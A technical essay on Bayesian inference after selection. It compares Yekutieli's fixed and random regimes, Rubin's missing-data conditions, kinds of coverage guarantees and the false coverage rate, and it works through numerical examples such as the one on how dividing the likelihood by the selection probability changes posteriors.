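Yekutieli illustrates the regimes with students whose true academic abilities θ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A student's grade Y is normal around θ with variance 1, and a college admits everyone with a grade above 0. A professor at the college wants to predict the ability of an admitted student whose grade was 1. The professor's students are pairs of ability and grade that passed together, so this is the random regime, and the prediction is the ordinary posterior mean, 0.5. A high-school teacher makes the same prediction under a rule that teachers may predict ability only for students whose grades qualify them for college. Yekutieli assigns the teacher to the fixed regime and gives the prediction as 0.10. (Direct numerical integration gives 0.09.)

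However, if each student takes one exam, the teacher and the professor predict the abilities of the same students, those who scored above 0. Among those who scored 1, the average true ability is 0.5, whoever makes the prediction. A teacher who predicted 0.10 would be too low by 0.4 on average.

A simpler population shows when the lower figure would be right. Suppose 10,000 students have ability −1 and 10,000 have ability 1. After one exam, 1,587 of the weaker students and 8,413 of the stronger students have passed. About 109 of the weaker and 797 of the stronger students have grades between 0.9 and 1.1, and the average ability of these 906 students is 0.76. Now suppose that everyone who fails retakes the exam until they pass, and that the teacher sees only the passing grade. All 20,000 then pass. About 684 weaker and 947 stronger students have grades in the same range, and their average ability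 is 0.16. The weaker students need more than six attempts on average, and a teacher who does not see those attempts should lower the prediction.

Yekutieli's definition also permits another reading, because he defines the joint distribution of parameter and data by the average loss the analyst wants to keep small. In the fixed regime, the analyst first averages the loss over the passing grades at each ability and then averages over abilities according to the prior. Each ability then keeps the weight it has in the whole school, although few of the weaker students pass. In the population above, with one exam each, an error about a weaker student who passed would count 5.3 times as much as an error about a stronger one. A teacher might want this so that predictions aren't systematically too high for weak students who got lucky. Under this weighting, 0.10 is the best prediction, but it is no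 longer the average ability of the students with that grade.

The mixed regime gives an intermediate answer. Suppose half the variance in ability lies between schools and half within them. Someone picks a school once and then draws new students from it until one passes, with a grade of 1. That student's predicted ability is 0.33. The other students' failures are evidence that the school's average ability is lower, which lowers the prediction for the student who passed.

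Rasines and Young vary the example so that the fixed regime clearly applies. Here θ is the average ability of a population, individual grades are normal around θ with variance 1, and someone at the university estimates θ from the grades of those admitted. Every grade, reported or not, is information about the same θ. If many admitted students have an average grade of 1.0, θ must be about 0.48, the value at which grades above 0 have a mean of 1.0. If the same person instead wants to estimate each admitted student's ability, each student has a separate parameter, and the random regime applies.

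### Senn's compounds recalculated

Yekutieli's version of Senn's example has two compounds with observed means of 0 and 2, a prior variance of 1 for the true effects, and a measurement variance of 4. If the effects are independent, the ordinary posterior mean for the winner, the second compound, is 2/5 = 0.4. Yekutieli argued that the effects of distinct compounds are constants drawn once, so the fixed regime is probably the right one. The selection probability is then the chance that the second compound has the higher observed mean, given both true effects. Dividing the likelihood by this probability gives more weight to the possibility that the second compound is actually worse, and lowers its estimate to 0.164. If the compounds share a class mean that accounts for half the variance in effects, the same adjustment lowers the estimate from 0.384 to 0.257.

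The mixed regime leaves both ordinary estimates unchanged. It keeps the class mean fixed and redraws the individual effects and the data. Each of the two compounds then has an even chance of winning whatever the class mean is, so s(λ) is constant.

The argument that the effects are constants does not settle the choice of regime. Yekutieli notes that a student's ability is an unknown constant for both the teacher and the professor, and he says that analysts must classify parameters case by case. The fact that the true effects stay the same from one test to the next does not settle it either. Suppose many laboratories each draw a pair of compounds, test the pair a hundred times and report the winner of every test. Every test has a winner, so no laboratory discards a test, and each pair of true effects leads to the same number of reports. Among the reports in which the winner scored 2 and the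 loser 0, the winner's true effect averages 0.4.

A laboratory can arrive at 0.164 in two ways. It can be interested in the second compound specifically and repeat the test until that compound wins, keeping no record of the tests the compound lost. Or it can choose to weight every pair of true effects equally, however rarely the second compound wins. A laboratory that screens two compounds once and follows up the better one does neither. If the prior is right, 0.4 is the correct average for its winners with these results.

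### When there is no sampling process to refer to

Many studies have no series of draws to classify. An economist who estimates the effect of one tax reform in one country has a single parameter and a single dataset, and nobody will draw another country from a population of countries or rerun the reform. Rasines and Young accept that both posteriors are correct under their own sampling schemes, but object that an analyst cannot call a parameter fixed or random without describing such a scheme, and that the scheme may not be well defined in some problems. García Rasines and Young (2023), in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference*, likewise call the regimes "notional".

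Rasines and Young recommend using the selection-adjusted posterior to avoid any bias. They still find the distinction useful because it separates two biases, the first from analysing the same parameter several times and reporting only the impressive results, and the second from being more likely to analyse parameters that look interesting. In the student example, admitted students have an average ability of 0.56, compared with 0 for all students. An ordinary posterior with the right prior accounts for the second bias, but it cannot correct for analyses that it leaves out.

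When each parameter has only one chance to pass, adjusting by default makes the estimates too low on average, by 0.4 for a student with a grade of 1. Harville pointed out that the adjusted posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior under the prior π(θ)/s(θ). In the student example, this prior gives an ability of −3 about four times as much weight as an ability of 0, and the weight continues to rise as ability falls. No analyst would choose it to describe the students. Rasines and Young defend it as protection for parameter values that rarely pass, which is an argument about how intervals perform when the true value is fixed.

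The economist and a reader can each ask how probable everything they now know would be for each value of θ, without choosing between regimes or imagining a rerun of the reform. If the economist ran only one regression and reports it, there are no earlier attempts to include, so the data enter through the ordinary likelihood. A reader who suspects that the economist tried several datasets on the same reform and published the best one has to include the others, and needs at least a rough idea of how many there were.

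### Rubin's conditions for ignoring missing data

Unreported results are missing data, so the theory of missing data applies to them. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and missing data*, showed that a Bayesian may ignore the process that causes the gaps if the data are *missing at random* and the parameter of that process is "distinct" from θ, which for a Bayesian means that the two are independent in the prior. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that later authors had defined "missing at random" in different ways, and they restated Rubin's version precisely. Data are missing at random if, given the observed values, the pattern of gaps that occurred is equally probable whatever the missing values are.

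To prove this, let ω be the unknown parameter of the process that causes the gaps, and L(θ) the likelihood of the observed values. If the data are missing at random, the probability of the gaps does not depend on the missing values, so it can be written as g(ω) and taken outside the average over those values. With independent priors π(θ) and π(ω), the joint posterior is then proportional to π(θ)L(θ) × π(ω)g(ω). Averaging over ω leaves a posterior for θ proportional to π(θ)L(θ), which is the same posterior the analyst would get by ignoring the process that caused the gaps.

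Published versions of the first condition, that data are missing at random, differ in a way that matters for selection. Seaman and colleagues describe a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a study in which large or small values might have gone missing but none did. Heitjan used Rubin's definition, which concerns only the gaps that occurred, and called the data missing at random because there were none. Diggle used a stronger definition, which covers every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, and disagreed because the chance of observing a value depended on the value. A Bayesian posterior needs only the weaker condition, but the stronger one is relevant to claims about repeated samples, including the coverage of Bayesian intervals.

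The statistician in the binomial example is in Heitjan's position if the scientist can show that there was only one experiment. No data are missing, so a Bayesian can use the ordinary posterior, even though the scientist would never have consulted the statistician about a count of 2. A frequentist still has to account for the counts that would not have led to a consultation.

Rubin's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for ignoring selection. When each experiment has its own θ, the unreported counts are missing because they were high, which violates the first condition. The posterior for the reported experiment's θ is still unaffected, because the missing counts concern other parameters that are independent of it.

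### Three conditions for ignoring selection

An analyst can use the unadjusted posterior without a selection term if the following conditions hold together.

1. *The posterior uses all the data on which the selection depended.* An analyst who picks the best of ten treatments and has all ten results satisfies this condition. One who sees only the winner's result does not, and this biases the estimate if the treatments share an unknown class mean, as in Senn's second simulation. The condition also covers information about the rule itself. If a company allows more adverse reactions before it withholds a result because it already suspects that its drug is risky, the threshold is evidence about θ, and Rubin's two parameters are not distinct.

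The data an analyst needs can depend on the question. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that selection on recorded characteristics cannot be ignored when the target is a population-wide quantity, such as the prevalence of an infection. Suppose 20% of older people and 5% of younger people are infected, the two groups are equally large, and 80% of a survey's participants are older. The survey can estimate the rate within each age group without correction. But its overall rate is 17%, while the population's is 12.5%, so the analyst has to reweight the age groups to match the population.

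2. *No unseen failed attempts concern the same parameter.* The attempts may be experiments, analyses of different outcomes that measure the same effect, or reruns of a product test. If the analyst has their results, they belong in the likelihood, and selection needs no further correction. If the analyst lacks the results, the likelihood has to allow for the attempts through their number or an assumption about when they would have stopped. Failed attempts on other parameters matter too if they carry information about a shared quantity that the analyst does not know, such as the average ability in a school.

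3. *The prior describes the parameters that were actually drawn.* Rubin's theorem does not guarantee this. It shows that two posteriors are equal, and with a bad prior they are equally wrong. A flat prior seldom describes the parameters that were drawn, and Yekutieli therefore treats a parameter with such a prior as fixed and adjusts for selection even when parameter and data were drawn together. In his simulated gene study, unadjusted 95% intervals from a flat prior contained only 65% of the selected parameters.

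The prior must also describe the parameters before selection. Suppose the college in the example bases its prior on the true abilities of students it admitted in earlier years. Those students had passed, so their abilities follow π(θ)s(θ) instead of π(θ). Combining that prior with the ordinary likelihood gives a predicted ability of 0.73 for students with a grade of 1, although their abilities average 0.5. The college can correct this by basing its prior on all applicants, or by keeping the prior based on admitted students and dividing the likelihood by s(θ).

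## Choosing the guarantee the analysis should give

When the three conditions hold, intervals from the unadjusted posterior contain the true value at the stated rate, on average over the parameters an analyst selects. Some statisticians want intervals to reach at least that rate for every possible true value, including unlikely ones. Intervals from an unadjusted posterior can fail this test even when all three conditions hold, so part of the dispute about selection is over what "correct" should mean.

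### Three ways to count the misses

Suppose a company tests many products, computes a 90% credible interval for each effect, and reports only the products that pass some rule. There are three ways to count how often the intervals are right:

- *Coverage averaged over the prior* counts every product, reported or not.
- *Coverage among the selected* counts all the reported products together.
- *Selective coverage* takes one product with a particular true effect, and counts only the datasets in which that product passes.

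An unadjusted posterior with the correct prior meets the first two standards. Let C(y) be an interval that contains posterior probability 1 − α for every y, and let m(y) be the density of the data averaged over the prior. The probability that a parameter passes and also lies inside its interval is

∫ P(θ ∈ C(y) | y) p(y)m(y) dy = (1 − α) ∫ p(y)m(y) dy.

The integral on the right is the overall chance of passing. Dividing by it leaves 1 − α for any selection function. Setting p(y) = 1 for all y gives the first standard, and using the company's actual rule gives the second.

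The calculation does not give the third standard, which requires selective coverage at each fixed θ, averaged over the data. A posterior averages over θ with the data fixed, so the calculation implies only that the selective coverage c(θ) averages 1 − α when each θ has weight π(θ)s(θ). The coverage could be 99% at common values of θ and zero at rare ones.

Bayesian intervals have uneven coverage even without selection. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, considers groups whose true means follow a normal distribution, with the measurement variance and the variance between groups both equal to 1. The 95% posterior interval covers the true mean of a group at the centre of the distribution 99% of the time, but the coverage falls to 78% for a group two units from the centre and 41% for a group three units away. Hoff points out that the outlying groups, such as counties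 with high household radon levels, often matter most.

### Rasines and Young's simulation

Rasines and Young examined how selection adds to this unevenness. In their simulation, Y is normal with mean θ and variance 0.2, the prior for θ is standard normal, and the analyst reports a 90% interval only if Y is positive. The posterior mean is Y/1.2, and the ordinary interval extends 0.67 on either side of it. Since Y is positive in every reported case, no reported interval extends below −0.67, so the selective coverage is zero for any θ below that value.

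Rasines and Young plot the coverage as curves. The numbers below come from direct calculation for the same model, with numerical integration for the last column.

| True θ | s(θ) | Ordinary interval, no selection | Ordinary interval, reported cases | Adjusted interval, reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 95% |
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 92% | 57% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 93% | 93% | 98% |
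| 0.5 | 0.87 | 92% | 98% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| 2 | over 0.99 | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The ordinary interval has very poor coverage at θ = −0.5, where the estimate still passes the selection rule 13% of the time. The selection-adjusted posterior's coverage varies much less with θ, although it covers moderate positive effects less often than the ordinary posterior. Its intervals can also be far wider. For an estimate barely above 0, the ordinary interval is −0.67 to 0.67, and the adjusted interval is about −2.3 to 0.2.

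Rasines and Young anticipate that a "purist" Bayesian would say the ordinary intervals are still right 90% of the time when averaged over the parameters that pass. This is correct, and the intervals fail at values that are rare among the reported cases. Under the simulation's prior, only 1.8% of reported effects are below −0.5, and 0.7% are below −0.67. Rasines and Young answer that most Bayesians would presumably still find the behaviour too extreme.

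Their answer appeals to other Bayesians' judgement, and a purist who trusts the prior has no reason to accept it. It is more persuasive to an analyst who is unsure of the prior. The purist's average depends on negative effects being as rare as the prior implies. If nearly all the candidates had effects around −0.5, the reported intervals would be right only 57% of the time. More data about each candidate may not help, because selection can leave a posterior miscalibrated even in large samples.

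### The false coverage rate

The purist's standard has a close frequentist counterpart. In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed judging reported intervals by their *false coverage rate* (FCR), the expected proportion that fail to contain their parameters. If an analyst reports R intervals and V of them miss, the FCR is the expected value of V/max(R, 1), so the proportion counts as zero when no intervals are reported.

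Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a way to keep the FCR below a chosen level q when the estimates are independent. An analyst who selects R of m parameters gives each an ordinary interval at level 1 − Rq/m. If the laboratory with ten treatments sets q at 5% and reports only the winner, the winner gets a 99.5% interval, or ± 2.81, which is the same as the Bonferroni interval. If it reports the best five, each gets a 97.5% interval, or ± 2.24.

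The original FCR holds the true parameters fixed and averages over the data. Yekutieli defined a Bayesian version that also averages over the prior, and a *positive* version that excludes cases where nothing is selected. He proved that ordinary credible intervals at level 1 − α have a positive FCR of exactly α if the parameters are independent draws from the prior and each is selected using its own data. Given that k parameters are selected, each of their intervals misses independently with probability α, so the expected proportion of misses is α for every k. This remains true if the analyst regards the parameters as fixed, because the FCR counts the errors in a single screening of all the candidates. An analyst who wants only this guarantee and has the right prior therefore does not need to divide by s(θ).

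Yekutieli's gene simulation shows how little we can learn about individual intervals from the FCR. It has 100,000 independent effects, most of them close to zero, each estimated with a standard error of 1. The analyst selects the 932 effects whose estimates are above 3.111 or below −3.111. The table compares four kinds of 95% interval, first over all the selected effects and then for two individual effects among them.

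| Method | Selected effects covered | Interval when y = 3.40 | Interval when y = 5.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, unadjusted | 65% | 1.44 to 5.36 | 3.63 to 7.55 |
| True prior, unadjusted | 95% | −0.11 to 4.20 | 2.62 to 6.55 |
| Flat prior, selection-adjusted | 96% | −0.04 to 4.64 | 3.26 to 7.52 |
| Benjamini and Yekutieli's FCR intervals | 95% | −0.10 to 6.90 | 2.09 to 9.09 |

The last three methods all perform well on the FCR. But the FCR interval for the smaller estimate extends to 6.90, although, given the selection, the true effect is probably below 3.40. Yekutieli objects that the FCR method widens every interval by the same amount, even though estimates near the threshold need the most correction and should move towards zero. The method also cannot use prior information and does not give a corrected point estimate.

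### Good averages can hide bad intervals

*Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) adds that methods designed to control the FCR achieve the right average coverage by covering the highest-ranked parameters too rarely and the moderately ranked ones too often. Readers usually care most about the highest-ranked parameters.

Neufeld and colleagues show a similar problem when only one parameter is selected. In their simulation, one candidate has a true effect of 4 and the rest have none, and the analyst puts a 90% Bonferroni interval around the largest estimate. The interval contained the selected effect in 98% of datasets overall. It always did when the best candidate was selected, but only 81% of the time when another candidate was. Neufeld and colleagues describe the analyst who selects another candidate as "wrong twice", for picking an inferior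 candidate and then overestimating its effect with too much confidence.

Selective coverage for every candidate would prevent this, and a sufficiently strict form of it also controls the FCR. *Selective Inference for Time-Varying Moderated Effects* (2024) gives a short proof. If, for every set of parameters the analyst might select, each interval misses its parameter at most 5% of the time when exactly that set is selected, then the expected proportion of misses is at most 5% for each set. It is therefore at most 5% overall.

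The FCR can exceed 5% even if each interval misses 5% of the time given only that its own parameter passed. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) proves this for prediction sets. Suppose that A alone, B alone, or both pass, each with probability 1/3, and that intervals miss 10% of the time when one parameter passes alone but never when both pass. Each parameter's interval then misses 5% of the time when that parameter passes. The FCR, however, is the average of 10%, 10% and 0%, or 6.7%, because a miss counts for more when there is only one interval.

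### The superintendent and the school

Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, ask who needs which guarantee, and what is lost by requiring selective coverage. In their example, a county tests a sample of pupils from each school, identifies the school that appears to be doing worst, and reports an interval for its true average. The county superintendent deals with whichever school the study identifies, and may be satisfied if the intervals are right 95% of the time across all such studies. The staff of any one school care how often the interval is right when the study identifies their school.

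The staff's guarantee can require very wide intervals. Hoff and Tokdar study intervals for the mean of the group with the largest estimate, when the estimates are normal. They prove that any interval with exactly 95% selective coverage, whatever the true means, has infinite expected width. Such an interval must have 95% coverage at each value of the runner-up's estimate. If it covered too often at some values and too rarely at others, the excess and the shortfall would have to cancel for every possible set of true means in the other groups, which is impossible. As in the ten-treatment trial, the interval is widest after a narrow win, because a group with a very low mean that happens to win will usually do so by a small margin.

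Requiring at least 95% instead of exactly 95% does not seem to help. Hoff and Tokdar prove that, for two groups with equal variances, any method whose interval shifts along with the data still has infinite expected width when the two true means are equal. They expect the same result for more groups.

An analyst who knew the true means of the other groups could do better. The chance that a group wins would then depend only on its own θ, so the analyst could build an interval with exact selective coverage, which Hoff and Tokdar call the *oracle*. They prove that its expected width is finite for two groups with equal variances. Since the other means are unknown in practice, Hoff and Tokdar estimate them by empirical Bayes, using the other groups' results to learn how the means are distributed and accounting for all these groups having lost.

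Their simulations compare these methods when one group's estimate exceeds those of fifty others, all with a standard error of 1. In the first setting, the other groups' true means have a standard deviation of 0.5 around 0. The empirical Bayes intervals had close to 95% selective coverage over a wide range of θ, including θ = −2, where the group is selected only about once in 55,000 tries. When it is selected, its estimate is typically near 2, about four standard errors too high. An ordinary interval extends only 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, and a Bonferroni interval extends 3.29, so both nearly always miss θ.

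When the other means were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.4, the coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals fell to around 80% for groups that almost never win. In a third setting, the other groups formed two clusters, and a version that assumed a single normal distribution did worse at low values of θ than one that estimated the distribution's shape. Ordinary intervals were generally the narrowest and had the poorest selective coverage for unlikely winners. Bonferroni intervals and those from a hybrid method that controls only the overall coverage were somewhat wider, empirical Bayes intervals were wider still, and the oracle's were usually the widest. Better selective coverage therefore required wider intervals, even when the other means were known.

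Hoff and Tokdar also describe how the two parties' Bayesian analyses would differ. The superintendent could use ordinary credible intervals, with a prior that resembles the actual spread of the schools. The staff would use the density of the data given that the study identified their school, with a wide prior for their own school and a realistic one for the others.

The staff's position depends on why they reject the superintendent's prior. If nobody knows anything that sets their school apart, the ordinary posterior's 95% interval contains the truth for 95% of identified schools with results like theirs, and the staff have no better estimate. If they know that their pupils did well in earlier years, they can include this in their school's prior. Selective coverage does not depend on anyone's prior, and it limits the chance that the published interval will exclude the truth if theirs is a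 good school that had an unlucky sample.

### Matching the guarantee to its user

Coverage averaged over the prior suits someone who makes decisions about all the parameters, or about everyone with the same data. Hoff's example is an insurer that charges one premium to all customers with the same number of claims. The analyst needs a good estimate of how the parameters are distributed but does not have to treat them as random draws. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) defines the same guarantee for a set of fixed parameters as the average coverage of their intervals.

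Coverage among the selected results suits people who deal with many of them, such as a company that launches whatever passes its tests or a journal's readers as a group. A Bayesian needs a prior that is accurate where selection takes place, usually in the tails, while a frequentist needs to know how many candidates there were.

Selective coverage suits someone who cares about one particular parameter. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* distinguishes asking how well drug A works, because drug A won a trial, from asking about the winning drug, whichever it is. A patient taking drug A cares about the first question, and the statistician in Mandel and Rinott's binomial example has a similar interest. To get selective coverage, the analyst must either know the selection rule well enough to calculate s(θ) or set aside data that played no part in the selection. *Exact post-selection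 inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) argues that requiring selective coverage is reasonable because data splitting, which most statisticians accept, gives coverage conditional on the selected model. Neufeld and colleagues also prefer this standard, but acknowledge that others may not and that it can leave an analyst with almost no power to detect an effect.

Some decisions do not depend on an interval. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that matter after a product test. Suppose two versions have true means of 1.0 and 0.8, but the test estimates them at 0.9 and 1.3, so the company launches the second. Its estimate is 0.5 above its own true mean and 0.3 above the best true mean. The difference of 0.2 is the *regret*, the loss from launching the wrong version. The 0.5 matters to a company that has to forecast sales, but a company that only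 has to choose a version cares about regret, which correcting the winner's estimate afterwards cannot reduce.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no method was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate for the winner was least biased when the versions differed greatly. When they were similar, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which repeatedly selects a winner on one part of the data and estimates its performance on another. Correcting the bias can also make an estimate more variable, so a company comparing a new version with an established one may no longer be able to tell whether switching is worthwhile.

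## Building a posterior that accounts for selection

The school staff in Hoff and Tokdar's example need a posterior that accounts for the selection rule, and so does a reader who suspects a run of unreported failures. Accounting for the rule adds the factor 1/s(θ) to the posterior. Hoff and Tokdar expect credible intervals from such a posterior to have reasonable selective coverage if the prior is fairly accurate. García Rasines and Young list applications of these posteriors, including an analysis of hop prices and a search for gene pathways.

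### The calculation in five steps

Suppose the researcher who reports a treatment only if its estimate exceeds 1.96 reports an estimate of 2.5. To keep the arithmetic short, let the true effect be 0, 1, 2 or 4, each with a prior probability of 25%.

1. Write down p(y) for every dataset that could have occurred, including those that would have led to no report. Here p(y) is 1 if y is above 1.96 and 0 otherwise.
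2. Compute s(θ) for each θ by averaging p(y) over the data that θ would produce. Here s(θ) = Φ(θ − 1.96).
3. Divide the likelihood by s(θ). The full density of the selected data is f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ), but p(y) is the same number for every θ once y is known, so it can be left out.
4. Multiply by the prior.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

| True effect θ | Likelihood of y = 2.5 | s(θ) | Likelihood divided by s(θ) | Unadjusted posterior | Adjusted posterior |
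|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0175 | 0.0250 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 30.7% |
| 1 | 0.1295 | 0.1685 | 0.77 | 20.6% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.3521 | 0.5160 | 0.68 | 56.0% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 0.1295 | 0.9793 | 0.13 | 20.6% | 5.8% |

The adjustment lowers the posterior mean from 2.15 to 1.17 and leaves the analyst almost unable to choose between effects of 0, 1 and 2.

When θ can take any value, the same steps work on a fine grid. For a normal estimate with a standard error of 1 and a flat prior, the peak of the adjusted posterior is also easy to find. The slope of log s(θ) is the average reported estimate at θ, minus θ. The slope of the log likelihood is y − θ. Subtracting the first slope from the second leaves y minus the average reported estimate, so the peak is at the θ for which reported estimates average exactly y. With the threshold at 1.96, reported estimates average 2.49 when the true effect is 1, so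 an estimate of 2.5 gives a peak close to 1.

Many selection rules are computer programs with no formula for s(θ). An analyst can estimate s(θ) by simulating data at a given θ, rerunning the program, and counting how often it makes the same selection. He and Liu (2026) point out in *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* that each simulated dataset that passes takes 1/s(θ) runs on average. With the threshold at 1.96, that is 40 runs when θ = 0 but about 2.8 million when θ = −3, and dividing by s(θ) matters most where s(θ) is small. Their method starts from the observed data, which are known to pass, and moves in small random steps, keeping a step only if the program makes the same selection again. In their experiments, this was often hundreds of times more efficient. He and Liu designed the method for frequentist tests, but a Bayesian with a normal estimate could use it too, because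 the average of the simulated estimates at each θ gives the slope of log s(θ), which determines s(θ) up to a constant that cancels.

### What the division removes

The density of a dataset that passes the rule is the product of two factors:

f(y; θ)p(y) = s(θ) × [f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ)].

The ordinary likelihood is the probability of passing selection, s(θ), times the density of the data given that they passed. Dividing by s(θ) removes the evidence from the fact that the estimate passed and keeps what the exact value of y adds.

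In the table, the estimate of 2.5 favours an effect of 2 over an effect of 0 by 20.1 to 1. Learning only that some estimate passed would favour an effect of 2 by 20.6 to 1, since the chance of passing is 0.516 if the effect is 2 and 0.025 if it is 0. The exact value therefore adds almost no evidence, and the little it adds slightly favours 0. An estimate of 4 would favour an effect of 2 by 403 to 1, or by 19.5 to 1 after dividing by 20.6.

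Rasines and Young compare conditioning on the pass or fail result to data splitting, with that result as the part of the data used for selection. *Inferactive data analysis*, by Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), gives a general reason for this conditioning. People are easily biased by what they see in the data before choosing a hypothesis, so the analysis should treat that information as already used.

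Passing is evidence about θ if the researcher ran only one experiment. An effect of 2 was then 20 times as likely as an effect of 0 to produce a report, and a Bayesian can object that the division discards this information. The objection fails if the researcher would have repeated the experiment until it passed, because every θ would then have led to a report eventually. Rasines and Young recommend the division in either case, to protect against failures that nobody reported.

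They also measured how much this protection widens the intervals when some of the data played no part in the selection. In their simulation, two independent estimates of θ each have a standard error of 0.22, and the analyst studies θ only if the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 0. The prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at 0 and longer tails than the normal. Over 10,000 selected cases, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.52 for the unadjusted posterior, 0.55 for the adjusted posterior, and 0.73 when only the second estimate was used. All three methods covered about 90% of the selected parameters. For small fixed values of θ, however, the unadjusted intervals covered the truth much less often than the other two.

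Adding noise before selection also preserves information. Suppose the researcher adds a standard normal draw to the estimate and reports the treatment if the sum exceeds 1.96. Using the selection probability that He and Liu give for rules of this type, the chance of selection is Φ((θ − 1.96)/√2). For an effect of 0, this is 0.083, compared with 0.025 without the noise. After an estimate of 2.5, the adjusted posterior probabilities of the effects 0, 1, 2 and 4 are 13.5%, 33.4%, 44.1% and 9.0%. These fall between the probabilities from the two posteriors in the table because a noisy rule depends less on the estimate. In their work on large samples, García Rasines and Young find more generally that dividing by s(θ) often makes a posterior wider, with heavier tails and sometimes a marked skew. They find that this effect is stronger for a fixed cutoff than for a rule with added noise.

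### Harville's reading as a change of prior

Steps 3 and 4 multiply the likelihood by π(θ)/s(θ), so Harville could reinterpret adjusting the likelihood as ordinary updating with a different prior.

In the four-effect example, dividing each prior probability of 25% by s(θ) and rescaling gives 81.8%, 12.1%, 4.0% and 2.1%. Adjusting for selection has the same effect as starting with this much more sceptical prior, in which 82% of treatments do nothing, and updating on the estimate of 2.5 with no term for selection.

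Harville favors the adjusted posterior because it makes the conclusions specific to settings with the same kind of selection. One way to understand this is to take π(θ) as describing the treatments that get reported. Dividing by s(θ) then recovers the distribution before selection, since if parameters follow π(θ)/s(θ) and each passes with probability s(θ), those that pass follow π(θ). This interpretation fits an analyst whose prior comes from earlier published effects.

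He adds that the approach can be useful even without selection, to make conclusions specific to a meaningful subset of the possible data. For example, a laboratory might publish all its results but know that readers act only on estimates above 1.96, and so analyse those estimates as if it had selected them. This use is harder to defend on Bayesian grounds, because with the right prior the unadjusted posterior is already correct on average within any subset of the data. Adjusting helps the laboratory only if it doubts its prior or wants a guarantee for each fixed θ.

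In his lecture notes, García Rasines also defends the changed prior as protection for values of θ that rarely pass selection. This explains what the prior does, but the prior still doesn't describe anyone's beliefs about the treatments. Suppose the laboratory halves its standard error and keeps the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. If effects of 0 and 1 were equally probable under the original prior, the changed prior's odds on 0 against 1 rise from 6.7:1 to 20.6:1, although nothing new is known about the treatments. The changed prior may also not be a probability distribution. With a standard normal π(θ) and a threshold of 1.96, π(θ)/s(θ) grows without limit as θ falls, so its total is infinite, although the posterior still has a total probability of 1.

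### Two genes out of 100,000

Yekutieli's gene simulation applies the adjustment with a flat prior. He drew 90% of the 100,000 true effects from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 0.1, and the other 10% from one with an average size of 1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to limit the expected share of false discoveries, set a threshold of ±3.111, and 932 genes passed it. This threshold depends on the data, but Yekutieli treats it as fixed because, with so many genes, any single estimate hardly affects it.

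The unadjusted flat-prior intervals contained 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Dividing by s(θ) raised coverage of the selected effects to 96.0%, close to the 95.3% obtained with the true prior and no adjustment.

For this rule, s(θ) = Φ(−3.111 − θ) + 1 − Φ(3.111 − θ), which is 0.0019 at θ = 0 and rises towards 1 as θ moves away from 0. One selected gene has an estimate of 3.40, just above the threshold. Without adjustment, an effect of 3.40 has about 324 times the likelihood of an effect of 0. But an effect of 3.40 is also 329 times as likely to pass the threshold, so dividing the likelihood by s(θ) gives the two effects almost equal support. With a flat prior, the adjustment changes the interval from (1.44, 5.36) to (−0.04, 4.64) and lowers the posterior mean from 3.40 to 1.88.

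Another gene has an estimate of 5.59. A gene with an effect near that value passes selection 99% of the time, so dividing by the probability of passing barely changes the likelihood there. The division multiplies the likelihood of an effect of 0 by more than 500, but the result is still less than one ten-thousandth of the likelihood at 5.59. The interval changes from (3.63, 7.55) to (3.26, 7.52), and the mean falls from 5.59 to 5.48.

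The true prior gives a mean of 1.68 for the gene at 3.40, close to the adjusted flat-prior mean of 1.88. For the gene at 5.59, it gives 4.59, which is 0.89 lower than the adjusted flat-prior mean. The division corrects estimates near the threshold, but it doesn't account for large effects being rare. It works well near the threshold partly because this rule seldom selects effects close to 0, and most of these genes have effects close to 0. The division shifts weight towards values of θ that rarely pass, whether or not any genes have those values.

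### How much depends on the stated rule

Now suppose the analyst would have reported the gene only if its estimate exceeded 3.111, and would have ignored a large negative one. The estimate is still 3.40, but the adjusted posterior changes greatly.

| Analysis of the gene with estimate 3.40 | Peak | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, unadjusted | 3.40 | 3.40 | 1.44 to 5.36 |
| True prior, unadjusted | 0 and 2.40 | 1.68 | −0.11 to 4.20 |
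| Flat prior, adjusted for the two-sided rule | 0.74 | 1.88 | −0.04 to 4.64 |
| Flat prior, adjusted for the one-sided rule | 0.19 | −2.87 | −15.41 to 3.91 |

A gene with a strongly negative effect would almost always pass the two-sided rule, through a negative estimate. It almost never passes the one-sided rule, so dividing by its chance of passing increases its likelihood enormously. In Yekutieli's example, an effect of −5.87 has a 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing an estimate above 3.111, and its likelihood at 3.40 is 8.73 × 10⁻²⁰. Dividing the likelihood by that chance gives 0.65, the same as for an effect of 3.40, so the two effects are equally plausible under the adjusted posterior.

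The interval is long because the estimate is close to the threshold. For very negative θ, the adjusted likelihood falls roughly like |θ| × exp(−d|θ|), where d is the distance from the threshold to the estimate. Here d is only 0.289, so the curve falls slowly. The ordinary likelihood falls much faster, like exp(−θ²/2).

Frequentist intervals that condition on selection have the same problem. Yekutieli's 95% confidence interval for this gene is −0.37 to 5.03 under the two-sided rule and −9.44 to 5.03 under the one-sided rule. Both approaches are sensitive to the selection rule because they divide by s(θ).

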